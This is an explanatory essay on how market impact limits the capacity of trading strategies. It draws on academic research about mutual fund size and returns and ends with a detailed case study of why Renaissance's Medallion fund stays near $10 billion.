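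Hey and colleagues found the same asymmetry for mistakes about the impact formula itself. A trader who assumes linear impact usually trades too cautiously and gives up some profit. A trader who assumes that costs grow more slowly with size than they do can lose money even with an accurate forecast. Past a certain point, a stronger forecast increases this trader's losses because they trade even more in response.

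It isn't clear how much of the impact is temporary. *Markets never forget*, a column in the trade publication Risk.net, argues that impact can move prices away from fundamental value for a long time. If so, a buyer may recover part of the impact cost by selling while the price is still high, and capacity would be somewhat larger than the round-trip calculation gives.

### Why fast strategies hold less money

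Prices usually move further in a month than in a day. If price changes are roughly independent, volatility over H days is √H times daily volatility. If a forecaster's predictions also have the same correlation r with the outcome at every horizon, the edge on an H-day trade is √H times the edge on a one-day trade. Capacity grows with the square of the edge, so it grows in proportion to H.

With r = 0.1, the typical edge on a one-day trade is 0.2% (a tenth of the 2% volatility). In the table, we apply this edge to our example share and assume the trader opens and closes the full position each time.

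| Holding period | Edge per trade | Capacity | Profit per year | Return on capital per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | 0.20% | $4.4 million | $0.7 million | 17% |
| 5 days | 0.45% | $22 million | $1.7 million | 7.5% |
| 21 days | 0.92% | $93 million | $3.4 million | 3.7% |

The daily trader has by far the best percentage return and makes the least money. If they used the monthly trader's $93 million, their impact would be about three times their edge and they would lose on every trade.

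Fast trading is much more reliable, though. Before costs, the daily trader has a yearly Sharpe ratio of about 1.6, compared with about 0.35 for the monthly trader. On this one share, the daily trader could reach a t-statistic of 2 in under two years, while the monthly trader would need more than thirty. The calculation also assumes that the monthly trader predicts a month ahead as well as the daily trader predicts a day ahead, which may be much harder. If a forecast is only useful for a day, holding the position for longer adds risk without adding expected profit.

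When costs are high, a trader can follow the forecast more slowly. Each time the forecast changes, they move only part of the way to the ideal position, so many short-lived changes cancel out before they have fully acted on them. *Slow decay of impact in equity markets* (2014) shows in a simple model that as trading gets more expensive, this becomes necessary to make any profit. But *Optimal Turnover, Liquidity, and Autocorrelation* (2021) points out that the trader then captures less of any opportunity that won't last.

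Hey and colleagues calculated how much more impact a strategy should accept when its forecast fades. The usual share is two thirds of the alpha, and the best strategy multiplies this by one plus the ratio of how long impact lasts to how long the forecast lasts. In their futures data, impact faded over about 0.2 days, so a strategy whose forecast fades over one day should give up 80% of its alpha to impact at any time.

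Impact can be a minor expense for slow strategies. *Is Trend Still Your Friend?* (2026) applies the square-root law to a trend-following strategy that trades about 9% of its portfolio a day at a participation rate of 1%, and finds that impact reduces its yearly Sharpe ratio by only about 0.1. The short-term version of this strategy stopped working after 2008 because its forecasts got worse. In the study, it stays unprofitable even with all trading costs removed, so having less capital wouldn't have made it profitable.

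### Why it helps to combine many forecasts

The simplest way to use more capital is to trade more assets. Someone who puts $111 million into our example share moves its price by 0.67%. Spreading the money evenly over a hundred similar shares would move each price by only 0.07%, but they would then need a forecast for each share.

Combining several forecasts for the *same* share helps in a different way. Suppose a trader has 25 weak signals, each with a correlation of only 0.02 with tomorrow's return and none related to the others. The edge from one signal alone is about 0.04%, which supports a position of about $180,000 and earns $24. Using each signal on a separate share would earn about $600 in total. Used together on one share, they have a combined correlation of 0.1, because the correlation grows with the square root of the number of signals. That gives the 0.2% edge from before, with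 its $4.4 million capacity and $3,000 profit. Twenty-five times as many signals allow 25 times the capital and earn 125 times the profit. (Positions as small as $180,000 are below the range where the square-root law fits well, so the exact ratio is doubtful.)

Combining signals also cancels many of the trades. If one signal favours buying a share and another favours selling it, a trader who combines them trades only the difference instead of paying for both orders. *Factor Models for Alpha Streams* (Kakushadze, 2014) notes that crossing trades internally in this way reduces turnover, which also lets the combined strategy use more capital.

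This depends on the signals being different. If every pair of our 25 signals has a correlation of 0.2, their combined edge is only about twice that of a single signal, instead of five times. Even an unlimited number of such signals would give less than 2.3 times the edge of a single signal and at most five times the capacity.

It is also hard to tell how different the signals are. Kakushadze describes firms that use computers to find many thousands of trading rules, but a year of daily results contains only about 250 observations. With so many more rules than observations, some combinations will look riskless in the historical data by chance. A firm that sizes its positions based on those combinations will trade far too much.

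## Do funds earn less as they grow?

If market impact reduces the edge on large positions, a fund's percentage return should fall as the fund grows. Economists have looked for this mostly in mutual funds, which pool the public's savings and publish their size, fees and returns. Mutual funds usually trade less aggressively than hedge funds, but there are thousands of them and their records go back decades.

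### Why a skilled manager can have ordinary returns

Studies since the 1960s have found that active mutual funds as a group don't beat passive ones, and that a fund's good years do little to predict how it will do the next year. Many economists concluded that the good years were luck. *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets* (Berk and Green, 2004) showed that skilled managers and sensible investors could produce the same pattern.

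Their model underlies Berk's point that money flows into a successful fund until new clients do no better there than elsewhere. Nobody in the model can see a manager's skill directly, so investors estimate it from past returns. As a fund grows, its return falls because trading costs more and the fund spreads its research more thinly. Once investors expect the fund to return no more after fees than a passive investment, its past success no longer predicts its future returns.

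Suppose a manager's alpha before fees falls in a straight line as they actively invest more. It is 6% on the first dollar and drops by one percentage point for every $100 million:

- With $100 million, alpha is 5% and the manager makes $5 million a year.
- With $300 million, it is 3% and the manager makes $9 million.
- With $500 million, it is 1% and the manager makes $5 million.
- With $600 million, there is no alpha left.

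If alpha is a − bq, where q is the amount actively invested, the best amount is a/2b and the manager makes a²/4b.

If the manager charges a yearly fee of 1.5% of assets, investors put $600 million into the fund. The manager actively invests $300 million and puts the rest in an index fund, which earns no alpha. The $9 million of alpha equals the 1.5% fee on the whole fund, so after fees investors earn the same as they would have by investing passively. If the fee were 1%, investors would put in $900 million and the manager would still collect $9 million.

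A less skilled manager, with a first-dollar alpha of 3% and the same slope, makes the most, $2.25 million, by managing $150 million. At a 1.5% fee, that manager's fund grows to $150 million. Both funds report an alpha of 1.5% before fees and zero after fees. Only the funds' sizes show that one manager makes four times as much as the other.

Berk and Green chose their model's parameters by eye to match data on how long funds survive and how investors respond to returns. With those parameters, a new fund that beats its benchmark by 10 percentage points in its first year grows by about 63%. A fund that does so in its tenth year grows by only 34%, because investors already have a firmer opinion of it. The parameters also imply that the average manager could earn an alpha of 6.5% on the first dollar, and that about 80% of managers could earn more than their fee on it. These estimates of skill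 depend on the model, and a different model might fit the same data with less skill. Farnsworth (2025), in *Mutual Fund Flows and Performance in Rational Markets (Revisited)*, argues that Berk and Green mishandle changes in fund size that come from investment returns, and offers an alternative model in which investors learn whether a manager has any skill.

The argument also depends on the fund accepting the money. A fund that turns away outside investors, as Medallion does, can keep a high percentage return.

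### Measuring skill in dollars

Percentage returns, before or after fees, can't distinguish the two managers in the example. *Measuring Skill in the Mutual Fund Industry* (Berk and van Binsbergen, 2014) proposes multiplying a fund's alpha before fees by its assets to calculate how much money the fund adds.

Peter Lynch added far more money each month at Fidelity's Magellan fund as it grew, though his performance got much worse in percentage terms. In his first five years, the fund had an alpha of 2% a month on about $40 million, or less than $1 million a month. In his last five years, alpha was only 0.2% a month, but assets grew to more than $10 billion, so the fund was adding over $20 million a month.

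Berk and van Binsbergen applied this measure to about 6,000 US mutual funds from 1977 to 2011. They compared each fund with the closest mix of index funds that Vanguard offered at the time. The average fund added $270,000 a month (about $3.2 million a year) in 2000 prices. That average gives more weight to funds that lasted longer. Counting every fund equally lowers it to $140,000 a month, because less skilled managers tend to go out of business sooner.

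The median fund lost $20,000 a month and only 43% of funds added any money, while the top 1% each added at least $7.8 million a month. About half of the average fund's $3.2 million a year came from holding a diversified portfolio, which an index fund also provides. The remaining $1.6 million or so came from choosing shares and timing the market.

Money added is a noisy measure, because one percentage point of luck on a $10 billion fund looks like $100 million of skill. Berk and van Binsbergen therefore checked whether funds with the strongest records went on to do well. The top tenth added around $2 million a month afterwards, and differences between funds lasted up to ten years, which luck alone shouldn't produce. A manager's current fee income predicted future money added even better than the past record did, so investors seem to be fairly good at spotting skill. But the average alpha after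 fees was indistinguishable from zero, so investors didn't profit from it.

### Does size itself lower returns?

All this fits Berk and Green's model, but it doesn't show that growth *causes* returns to fall. Comparing large funds with small ones can't show this either, because large funds probably have better managers. The two funds in the example above have the same alpha before fees, so a researcher comparing them would find that size has no effect, even though it lowers the returns of both.

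Pástor, Stambaugh and Taylor (2015), in *Scale and Skill in Active Management*, dealt with this by comparing each fund with itself at different sizes, which removes any fixed difference in skill. They used data on 3,126 US share funds from 1979 to 2011, mainly the better records from 1993 onwards. But a fund grows after lucky returns, and its next returns will probably be lower even if size does no harm. To correct for this, they used each fund's earlier sizes to predict its later ones, and measured each return against the returns that followed it.

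With that correction, an extra $100 million lowered a fund's return by about 0.025 percentage points a year, a drop statistically indistinguishable from zero. But $100 million is a small amount for the biggest funds. If the estimate were right and the effect stayed linear, an extra $10 billion would lower a fund's return by 2.5 percentage points a year.

The size of the whole industry had a clearer effect. When active funds' share of the US stock market rose by one percentage point, the typical fund's return fell by almost 0.4 percentage points a year (about 0.2 in the data going back to 1979). That share rose from 2.4% in 1979 to a peak of 18.6% in 2008. The drop in returns was larger for funds that traded a lot or held small companies, as expected if market impact were the cause. The pattern also resembles the earlier example of ten traders who find the same edge and together push the price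 too far.

Pástor and colleagues used these estimates to calculate what funds would have earned without competition or size effects. By that measure, the average fund's skill rose from 0.24% a month in 1979 to 0.42% in 2011. Funds' actual returns relative to their benchmarks showed no upward trend, because the better managers were entering a more crowded market. But the evidence comes from one history of the industry, which grew for most of the period, so it's hard to rule out that other changes over the same years made markets harder to beat.

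*How Much Does Size Erode Mutual Fund Performance* (Reuter and Zitzewitz, 2021) comes closer to an experiment by using the ratings that the company Morningstar gives to funds. Morningstar ranks each fund against similar funds by past returns, adjusted for risk. A fund with only a few years of history gets five stars if it ranks in the top 10% and four if it ranks just below that. Managers just above and just below the cutoff should be almost equally skilled, but investors send more money to the five-star funds.

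Over the next two years, five-star funds received about 6% more new money than comparable four-star funds. Reuter and Zitzewitz found no meaningful effect on returns, either for funds overall or in any category they examined. A 2015 draft of the study, which covered nearly every US mutual fund between 1996 and 2009, also looked at funds that specialise in one sector. Among these, five-star funds received 14% more new money, and their returns still weren't clearly lower as a result.

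The draft also tests Berk and Green's explanation for why good performance doesn't last. Reuter and Zitzewitz estimated that a fund that beats its peers by one percentage point this year will beat them by about 0.09 points next year. Correcting for the effect of growth left that figure almost unchanged, with a plausible upper limit of 0.14. The numbers Berk and Green chose for their model imply 0.42. So the average fund doesn't seem to have much skill hidden by its size, and luck probably explains more of the good years than the model suggests.

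### Why the estimates disagree

Part of the disagreement comes from what each study can detect. In the example fund, 6% more money would lower alpha before fees from 1.5% to about 1.42%. Reuter and Zitzewitz say their estimates are precise enough to rule out effects large enough to explain why performance doesn't last, but we can't infer from 6% growth over two years what happens to a fund that grows a hundredfold. They also compare funds at the same moment. If the whole industry has become too large, four-star and five-star funds both earn less, and comparing them doesn't reveal the effect.

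The method that Pástor and colleagues used to avoid bias can miss a real effect. In one of their simulations, size reduced returns, but the method detected this only about 20% of the time. Berk and Green's mechanism makes detection even harder, because investors move money until funds have similar expected returns.

Later work has strengthened the case that funds earn less as they grow. Zhu refined the method in 2018 and found a statistically significant effect of fund size, especially when measuring growth in percentages rather than dollars. Adams, Hayunga and Mansi then argued that data errors in a small number of observations produced both this result and the earlier one about industry size. In *Diseconomies of Scale in Active Management*, Pástor, Stambaugh and colleagues (2021) replied that half of the 168 disputed observations on industry size came from a single fund, the Growth Fund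 of America, which was the country's largest active fund and belonged in the sample. Both results held when they cleaned the data further and used statistical methods that give less weight to extreme cases. This seems to answer the charge of data errors convincingly, though Zhu co-wrote the reply.

The effect of size also depends on what a fund trades. Pástor and colleagues cite studies that found size reduced returns only among funds holding small companies or shares that are hard to trade. They also cite a study of 27 countries that found the effect in US funds but not elsewhere. A mutual fund with a few hundred million dollars in large companies may be far below its capacity, so a little growth would barely reduce its returns. Hedge funds are closer to the traders in our earlier examples, and Pástor and colleagues cite a 2008 study by Fung and others as evidence that their returns fall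 with size too.

### When a better forecast loses more money

Fund managers change their methods as they grow, which makes their records hard to interpret. A backtest avoids this because researchers can vary the investor's wealth and see exactly what the investor would buy. Jensen, Kelly and colleagues (2023), in *Machine Learning and the Implementable Efficient Frontier*, did this with machine-learning models that trade large US shares. (Three of the four authors work for or advise AQR.)

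The models used 115 characteristics of each company, such as its valuation and recent returns. They traded once a month from 1981 to 2020, learning only from earlier data at each step. Buying or selling 1% of a stock's daily trading volume cost 0.1% of the trade's value, and that percentage rose in proportion to the trade's size, so doubling a trade quadrupled its cost in dollars.

The usual approach is to train a model to predict next month's returns and then build a portfolio from its predictions. One version balanced expected return against risk but ignored trading costs. Its yearly Sharpe ratio before costs was 2.0, the highest of any method in the study, but it traded about 56 times the investor's capital every month. For an investor with $10 billion, trading costs made its return heavily negative.

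Jensen and colleagues instead trained a model to choose the portfolio directly, scoring it on return minus trading costs and a penalty for risk. This table compares their method with two others for an investor with $10 billion at the end of 2020. Returns are yearly and above the riskless rate.

| Method | Return before costs | Trading costs | Sharpe ratio before costs | Sharpe ratio after costs |
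|---|---|---|---|---|
| Buy the tenth of shares with the best forecasts, bet against the worst tenth | 17% | 197% | 1.10 | −11.87 |
| Forecast first, then allow for costs | 13% | 2.4% | 1.36 | 1.11 |
| Include costs in training | 20% | 0.8% | 1.43 | 1.38 |

(Costs can exceed 100% because the backtest keeps the investor's wealth at a fixed share of the market, in effect replacing lost money.)

Models trained without accounting for trading costs rely on patterns that fade quickly, such as the tendency of a share that did badly last month to recover. These patterns are real, but using them means replacing much of the portfolio every month. The cost-aware model relied more on signs of value and company quality, which change slowly, and traded less in low-volume shares. The second method in the table also accounts for costs, but only after the model has learned to make short-term forecasts. Without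 extra tuning, this method would have left the investor worse off, after adjusting for risk, than holding only the riskless asset. *Artificial Intelligence in Equity and Crypto Markets*, a 2026 survey, recommends comparing these systems with simple alternatives, including not trading at all.

The figures below are estimates for other levels of wealth, scaled from the $10 billion results. They assume the investor makes the same trades in proportion to wealth, so percentage costs rise in line with wealth, as in the straight-line example.

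| Investor's wealth | Best and worst tenths: return after costs | Costs included in training: return after costs |
|---|---|---|
| $100 million | 15% | 20% |
| $1 billion | −3% | 20% |
| $10 billion | −181% | 19% |
| $100 billion | about −1,950% | 12% |

The cost-blind strategy stops making money at a fund size of about $850 million. Its dollar profit peaks at roughly $35 million a year, when the fund is half that size. The cost-aware strategy makes about $1.9 billion a year on $10 billion.

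Jensen and colleagues let the model adjust its trades to the investor's wealth, as a sensible investor would. The best available combinations of risk and return still got worse as wealth rose from almost nothing to $1 billion, $10 billion and $100 billion. As in Vangelisti's simulations, a larger investor has to give up some good trades that have become too expensive. In their theoretical model, a huge investor holds what they call the "maximum dollar portfolio" but keeps most of its wealth in the riskless asset, where it earns no trading profit.

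The backtest's cost formula may overstate the cost of very large trades. It assumes a cost of 1% for trading a tenth of a share's daily volume, while the square-root law, with 2% daily volatility and Y set to 1, gives an average cost of about 0.4%. But other assumptions in the backtest inflate its profits. An investor in 1981 wouldn't have known about many of the 115 characteristics or had the computing power to run these models, and the simulation has no rivals who learn the same patterns. Taken literally, the last row of the table implies $12 billion a year from one strategy. This result is much better evidence about the value of allowing for costs than about how much money was available.

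The main idea has held up since. The study is now in press at *The Review of Financial Studies* (Malamud, Jensen and colleagues, 2026). *Machine Learning Meets Markowitz* (Wang, Gao and colleagues, 2026) also reports better results from training forecasts and portfolio choice together. In that approach, the best achievable returns again depend on each investor's constraints and trading frictions.

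The forecasts themselves may no longer work as well. CXO Advisory's *Reassessing Use of Machine Learning in Stock Portfolio Construction* summarises *All Sizzle, No Steak!*, a preliminary paper from May 2026 that extended earlier machine-learning tests through 2023. The gains had weakened, especially after 2020, and came mostly from hard-to-trade shares of small companies. Those results are before costs, so a large investor would have kept even less.

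## Why does the most successful trading fund stay small?

A real fund with a long record is better evidence of what prediction can earn than a backtest, because a real fund has to compete with other traders. The best public record belongs to the trading firm Renaissance Technologies' Medallion fund, which made an average of 66% a year before fees from 1988 to 2018. Renaissance turned away outside money for most of that time, and from 2010 it kept the fund at about $10 billion.

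### How Medallion came to be closed

James Simons, a mathematician and former code-breaker, set up a trading business in 1978 and renamed it Renaissance in 1982. The Economist's *A life's rich tapestry* gives the later year as its founding date. Much of the early trading relied on human judgement about currencies and commodities. Its Medallion fund opened in March 1988 to trade futures using mathematical models, and made little in its first two years. Elwyn Berlekamp, a game theorist from Berkeley, then rebuilt the system around much shorter trades, and in 1990 the fund made 55% after fees.

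Robert Mercer and Peter Brown, who had worked on speech recognition at IBM, got a system for trading shares to work in 1995, and PWL Capital (2020) dates Medallion's take-off from then. There are thousands of shares to trade but far fewer futures markets, so the fund could now invest much more money using similar methods.

The fund closed to outsiders in two steps. Renaissance stopped accepting new outside investors in 1993 but let the existing ones stay. It later returned their money too, and by 2005 the fund belonged almost entirely to staff and people connected with them. Sources therefore date the closure differently. *Famed Medallion Fund “Stretches … Explanation to the Limit,” Professor Claims* (Whyte, 2020) gives 1993, while Institutional Investor's *Renaissance suffers huge losses October* gives 2005.

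Medallion had about $120 million when it first closed to new investors in 1993, and it later grew roughly eightyfold. Better models and more markets greatly increased the amount it could trade profitably.

### What it earned

Most of the public figures come from *The Man Who Solved the Market*, a 2019 book by the journalist Gregory Zuckerman. These are some of the years he lists:

| Year | Return before fees | Return after fees | Fund size | Trading profit |
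|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1988 | 16.3% | 9.0% | $20 million | $3 million |
| 1989 | 1.0% | −4.0% | $20 million | about zero |
| 1990 | 77.8% | 55.0% | $30 million | $23 million |
| 1995 | 52.9% | 38.3% | $462 million | $244 million |
| 2000 | 128.1% | 98.5% | $1.9 billion | $2.4 billion |
| 2002 | 51.1% | 25.8% | $5.2 billion | $2.7 billion |
| 2008 | 152.1% | 82.4% | $5.2 billion | $7.9 billion |
| 2010 | 57.5% | 29.4% | $10 billion | $5.8 billion |
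| 2012 | 56.8% | 29.0% | $10 billion | $5.7 billion |
| 2018 | 76.4% | 40.0% | $10 billion | $7.6 billion |

Medallion charges very high fees. It began by charging 5% of assets a year plus 20% of profits, and raised the profit share to 36% in 2001 and 44% in 2002. In 2018 the 5% fee reduced the return from 76.4% to 71.4%, and the firm took 44% of the remainder, leaving investors with a 40% return. (Institutional Investor reports a 4% management fee, but Zuckerman's yearly figures only add up with 5%.) Since the staff own most of the fund and some of them own the firm, much of this money moves from one group of insiders to another.

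Bradford Cornell, a finance professor at the University of California, Los Angeles, analysed the fund's returns in *Medallion Fund: The Ultimate Counterexample?* (2019). Before fees, the fund had no losing year in 31 years, and $100 invested at the start of 1988 would have grown to $398.7 million by the end of 2018, a compound return of 63.3% a year. CXO Advisory reports average annual returns from Cornell's paper of 66.1% before fees and 39.2% after, with standard deviations of 31.7% and 20.3%.

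Nobody could have earned the $398.7 million. Compounded after fees, the same $100 becomes about $2 million. If the fund's original $20 million had grown at the rate before fees, it would have reached $80 trillion, roughly the combined value of all listed companies in the world at the time. Medallion's actual trading profits over the 31 years were a little over $100 billion.

Guo and Liu (2024), in *Is the annualized compounded return of Medallion over 35%?*, object to compounding the fund's yearly returns and propose an estimate based on fund sizes and trading profits. They have a point if the question is how rich an investor could have become. But analysts compound yearly returns to remove the effect of money entering and leaving a fund, and 63.3% seems a fair measure of how well Medallion traded the money it had.

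### How a small advantage becomes a steady return

In 2014 a US Senate subcommittee investigated how hedge funds, chiefly Renaissance, had used certain bank contracts to borrow money and cut their taxes. Brown, by then co-chief executive, told the senators that the firm's models were right "only slightly more often than not". According to Institutional Investor's *The Secret to Medallion's Returns*, he also said that without leverage the models produced "modest returns with very low volatility". The subcommittee found that Renaissance could borrow $17 for every dollar it invested and made some 26 to 39 million trades a year, many lasting only seconds.

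Mercer reportedly told a friend that Medallion was right on 50.75% of its trades. Suppose that each trade wins or loses the same amount. A trader with that record loses 49.25% of the time, so their average gain is 1.5% of the amount at stake, and the outcome of any one trade is almost pure luck. Over many trades the profit becomes more reliable, because the expected total gain grows in proportion to the number of trades, while the random variation in the total grows only with the square root of that number.

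Richard Grinold, an investment researcher, turned this into a rule in 1989 and called it the fundamental law of active management:

**yearly Sharpe ratio ≈ skill per forecast × √(number of independent forecasts per year)**

Skill here is the correlation between forecasts and outcomes. For trades that win or lose equal amounts, that correlation is the 1.5% from above, or 0.015. (Strictly, the law is about returns relative to a benchmark, but that makes little difference for a fund that doesn't depend on the market going up.)

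| Independent forecasts per year | Yearly Sharpe ratio | Chance of a losing year |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.15 | 44% |
| 1,000 | 0.47 | 32% |
| 10,000 | 1.5 | 7% |
| 100,000 | 4.7 | about one in a million |

The formula counts only independent forecasts. Treating all 30 million trades as independent gives a Sharpe ratio of about 82, which is absurd. From Cornell's averages, Medallion's Sharpe ratio before fees was about 2, which would take only about 18,000 independent forecasts a year. The yearly figures probably understate how steady the fund was, since much of their variation comes from a few very good years. Still, most of the trades must have been small pieces of the same positions, or bets on the same pattern in many shares at once.

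Leverage can turn small, steady returns into large ones. If Medallion had always borrowed $17 for every dollar of its own, which it probably didn't, its 66% annual return would have required a return of only about 3.7% a year on the positions themselves. The yearly standard deviation of the positions' returns would have been less than 2%, so "modest returns with very low volatility" is a fair description of them.

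Whyte describes Medallion as holding thousands of short-term positions, some for up to a week or two. If the average position lasted two trading days, a return of 3.7% a year would be about 0.03% per position, or $3 on every $10,000, after trading costs. This roughly agrees with Mercer's hit rate, since 1.5% of a 2% price move is also 0.03%. Campbell Harvey of Duke University, who commented on Cornell's paper, thinks Renaissance must be extremely good at trading cheaply. With margins this small it would have to be, because an extra cost of a few hundredths of a percent per position would wipe out the profit.

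### What the cap means in dollars

At a 66% annual return, Medallion earns $6.6 billion a year on $10 billion. If it pays out all its profits, it earns $99 billion over 15 years. If it instead reinvested them at the same return, the fund would grow to more than $20 trillion over that time. In the fifteenth year alone, it would have to take about $8 trillion from other people in the markets.

Renaissance's Medallion fund made at least 29% after fees in every year from 2010 to 2018, yet it stayed at around $10 billion throughout. "They are closed, and whatever profit they make, they pay out," Harvey told Whyte.

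Under the square-root law, a trader at capacity loses two thirds of their edge to market impact. If they double all their positions, they lose 94% of it, and their total profit falls by about two thirds. If this law holds and Medallion's capacity is $10 billion, then with the same leverage the fund would earn around $2.3 billion a year at $20 billion and nothing at $22.5 billion.

But the fund's annual profit grew when it nearly doubled in size. From 2002 to 2009, with a little over $5 billion, it averaged 81% a year before fees and made about $4.2 billion a year. From 2010 to 2018, with nearly twice as much, it averaged 72% and made about $7.1 billion a year. So $5 billion was probably below the fund's capacity, at least by the end of the 2000s.

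This is an imperfect test because, over the same years, the markets grew and Renaissance presumably improved its models. The earlier average also includes the two best years of all, 2007 and 2008. Renaissance may also have used the extra capital to replace borrowing, in which case its positions grew less than the fund did. The record shows that Medallion could invest $10 billion very profitably, but we can't tell from it how the fund would have done with $15 billion.

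### The funds that outsiders can buy

Renaissance does manage a lot of money for outside investors. It opened the Renaissance Institutional Equities Fund in 2005 and later added Institutional Diversified Alpha. Both trade with computer models, but neither uses Medallion's strategy, and the equities fund holds its shares for much longer than Medallion does. Their results are similar to those of ordinary funds.

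| Period | Institutional Equities | Diversified Alpha | Medallion |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 21.5% | 10.7% | 25% or 35.6% after fees |
| 2018 | 8.5% | 3.2% | 76% before fees, 40% after |
| March 2020 | −17% | −13% | undisclosed |
| 2025, to the end of July | 5.6% | 6.5% | undisclosed |
| 2026, to the end of October | 12.3% | 22.4% | undisclosed |

The lower of the two Medallion figures for 2016 comes from Morningstar's *Medallion Fund Is Like No Other* (2020), and the higher from Zuckerman. For 2018, the 40% that Medallion's investors received is the right figure to compare with the other funds' results, rather than the 76% that people often use. The 40% is still almost five times the equities fund's return.

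The gap was widest in 2020. When the pandemic hit the markets in March, the outside funds suffered the losses in the table, which come from New York Post figures cited in investingLive's *Not even the greatest hedge fund in history dodged the rout* (2020). By mid-April Medallion was up 24% for the year, according to the HFR headline *Renaissances $10 Billion Medallion Fund Gains 24% Year to Date*. Later press reports put its full-year gain at 76%, while the equities fund lost about a fifth of its value and Diversified Alpha about a third.

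The two funds' returns have been uneven since. Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies suffers another tough month* (2025) reports gains for both up to July 2025. Taub's *Renaissance’s Public Funds Stage Double-Digit Comeback in November* (2025) reports that the equities fund gained 12.65% in November, which left it up 2.34% for the year and implies that it had been down about 9% at the end of October. In October 2026, when many well-known hedge funds lost money, the equities fund gained 6% and Diversified Alpha 4.6%, according to Hedgeweek's *Renaissance Technologies gains 6% in October as hedge fund peers suffer losses*.

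Renaissance is far bigger than its Medallion fund. According to *骤降99%！量化之王，清仓式减持* (2026), an article in the Chinese newspaper Securities Times (证券时报), the firm reported about $73.4 billion of US shares and similar holdings on 30 September 2026. In three months it had cut its stake in the chipmaker Nvidia from 7.09 million shares to about 23,000. The filing covers the whole firm and leaves out bets on falling prices, so we can't tell from it what any one fund owned.

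These funds come from the same firm as Medallion, so access to its researchers and data evidently isn't enough to produce Medallion's returns on a larger, slower portfolio. That fits the earlier calculation, in which the trader with the longest holding period made the lowest percentage return. The lower returns may also have other causes, since the staff have a strong incentive to keep the best ideas for their own fund, and the outside funds aim for different risks.

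### Other reasons to keep it small

Keeping Medallion small makes sense for Renaissance only if extra money wouldn't bring in much extra profit. If the fund could earn 66% on any amount, an outsider who invested $1 billion would pay the firm about $318 million a year in fees, without reducing anyone else's returns. Renaissance's staff surely want to make as much as they can, and in that case they would make more by letting outsiders in.

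Suppose instead that the fund makes $6.6 billion a year however much capital it has. With $11 billion in the fund, the outsider's share of the profit is $600 million. The outsider keeps about $308 million of that after fees, and the insiders earn that much less. Staff ownership therefore explains why insiders get the places in the fund, but only if something else already limits the number of places.

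Renaissance has a fund called Kaleidoscope, open only to employees and people connected with them, which invests in Medallion and in both outside funds. This is a further hint that insiders are limited in how much they can put into Medallion. Some may just want to spread their risk, but if they could invest as much as they liked in a fund that makes 40% after fees, it's hard to see why many would want the one that made 3.2%.

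Risk is a more serious rival explanation. A fund that borrows $17 for every dollar of its own loses all its capital if its positions fall by about 5.6%, and larger positions are harder to sell quickly. In his statement to the Senate, quoted in Accounting Today's *Renaissance Avoided More Than $6 Billion Tax, Senators Say*, Brown said the world was "littered with financial institutions that failed after putting too much trust in their models". Medallion's managers had a scare in August 2007, when many quantitative funds lost money at the same time. Paying out profits also protects the people who receive them, because later losses don't affect money that has already left the fund.

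The bank contracts that the Senate examined partly protected Renaissance against this danger. Renaissance paid a bank a premium for an option on a basket of shares, and then directed the trading in that basket. The bank put up most of the money. If losses came close to using up the premium, the option ended, and the bank bore any further loss. Renaissance made about $34 billion of its profits through these options. That is around a third of all the trading profit in Zuckerman's list, so the Senate's investigation supports at least the rough scale of his figures.

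Renaissance paid out the fund's profits, as we would expect from a firm that was short of good trades rather than money. If the limit had been how much banks would lend, Renaissance should have kept the profits in the fund and used them in place of loans.

Tax probably explains some of the payouts, since US investors in this kind of fund owe tax on their share of the profits even if the fund keeps the cash. But Medallion pays out nearly all its profits, which is more than investors need to cover the tax. The options also had a tax advantage. Renaissance held them for more than a year and treated the profits as long-term gains, which the US taxes at a lower rate, although the trades inside them often lasted only seconds. The subcommittee thought this might have saved more than $6 billion in tax. Renaissance defended the options as a source of loans and protection, and in 2021 its insiders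 agreed to a settlement with the tax authorities that press reports valued at up to $7 billion. The tax rules don't give the firm a reason to stop at $10 billion, because a larger profit would bring a larger tax saving.

Limited capacity therefore seems the best explanation, probably along with caution about risk. But Renaissance has never published an estimate of Medallion's capacity. It also hasn't disclosed how much the fund loses to market impact, how its leverage has changed, or which markets its profits come from. Without that information, nobody outside the firm can say how close $10 billion is to the peak.

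### Does Medallion refute market efficiency?

Cornell calls Medallion "the ultimate counterexample" to market efficiency, and found no reward for risk that could explain its returns. PWL Capital notes that the fund had negative loadings in Cornell's analysis, which means that it tended to do better when the usual sources of risk, such as the share market, had poor returns. If markets are efficient, a fund like that should earn less than a safe investment. A reviewer of Zuckerman's book for the CFA Institute agrees with Cornell, and says that even the weak form of the efficient market hypothesis is false if past movements in price and volume help to predict later ones, as Medallion's models assume.

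Medallion's average return is about 11 standard errors above the riskless rate. That is too far for luck to explain, even though the fund is famous only because it did better than thousands of others. A hidden risk of disaster is harder to rule out, because a highly leveraged fund can look safe for decades. One piece of evidence against it is that Medallion had its best year in 2008, which was a disaster for most investors.

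A hedge fund consultant who read Cornell's paper told Whyte that it was wrong to compare Medallion with ordinary investments. The consultant sees Medallion as a technology business that needs some capital but not a lot, and would compare it with firms such as Hudson River Trading, which trade very fast with their own money. This is a good objection to the 66%, because profit divided by capital is not very informative if the business is really limited by its researchers, its computers and the supply of good trades. The objection is weaker as a defence of market efficiency. Part of the profit may be a market maker's normal pay for being ready to trade, but Renaissance told the Senate that its models make forecasts, and those forecasts would be useless if prices already reflected everything in the data.

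Cornell's own comparison supports the consultant in a way. He calculated that $100 would have grown to $331,288 for an investor who knew every month whether US shares would beat Treasury bills and always held the better of the two, against $1,910 for one who held shares throughout. The larger sum is still less than a thousandth of Medallion's total before fees, although Medallion's forecasts were barely better than a coin toss. Medallion applied its forecasts to thousands of assets and traded with borrowed money, while Cornell's hypothetical investor used perfect knowledge of one market only twelve times a year, without leverage.

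Kenneth French of Dartmouth College, who built much of modern asset pricing with Fama, seemed less troubled by Medallion. "It appears that they're just better than the rest of us," he told Whyte. In Grossman and Stiglitz's model, informed traders only just cover their costs, because anyone can buy the same research. Medallion made $7.6 billion in 2018, or about $25 million for each of Renaissance's roughly 300 employees, so its research must be hard for rivals to buy.

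Medallion's record makes it very hard to defend the strict claim that nobody can earn alpha from public data, but the looser claim that prices are nearly right is still quite plausible. US shares alone were worth about $30 trillion in 2018, and Medallion's profit would have been 0.025% of that even if it had all come from US shares. Morningstar calls the fund a useful counterexample that holds few lessons for other investors.

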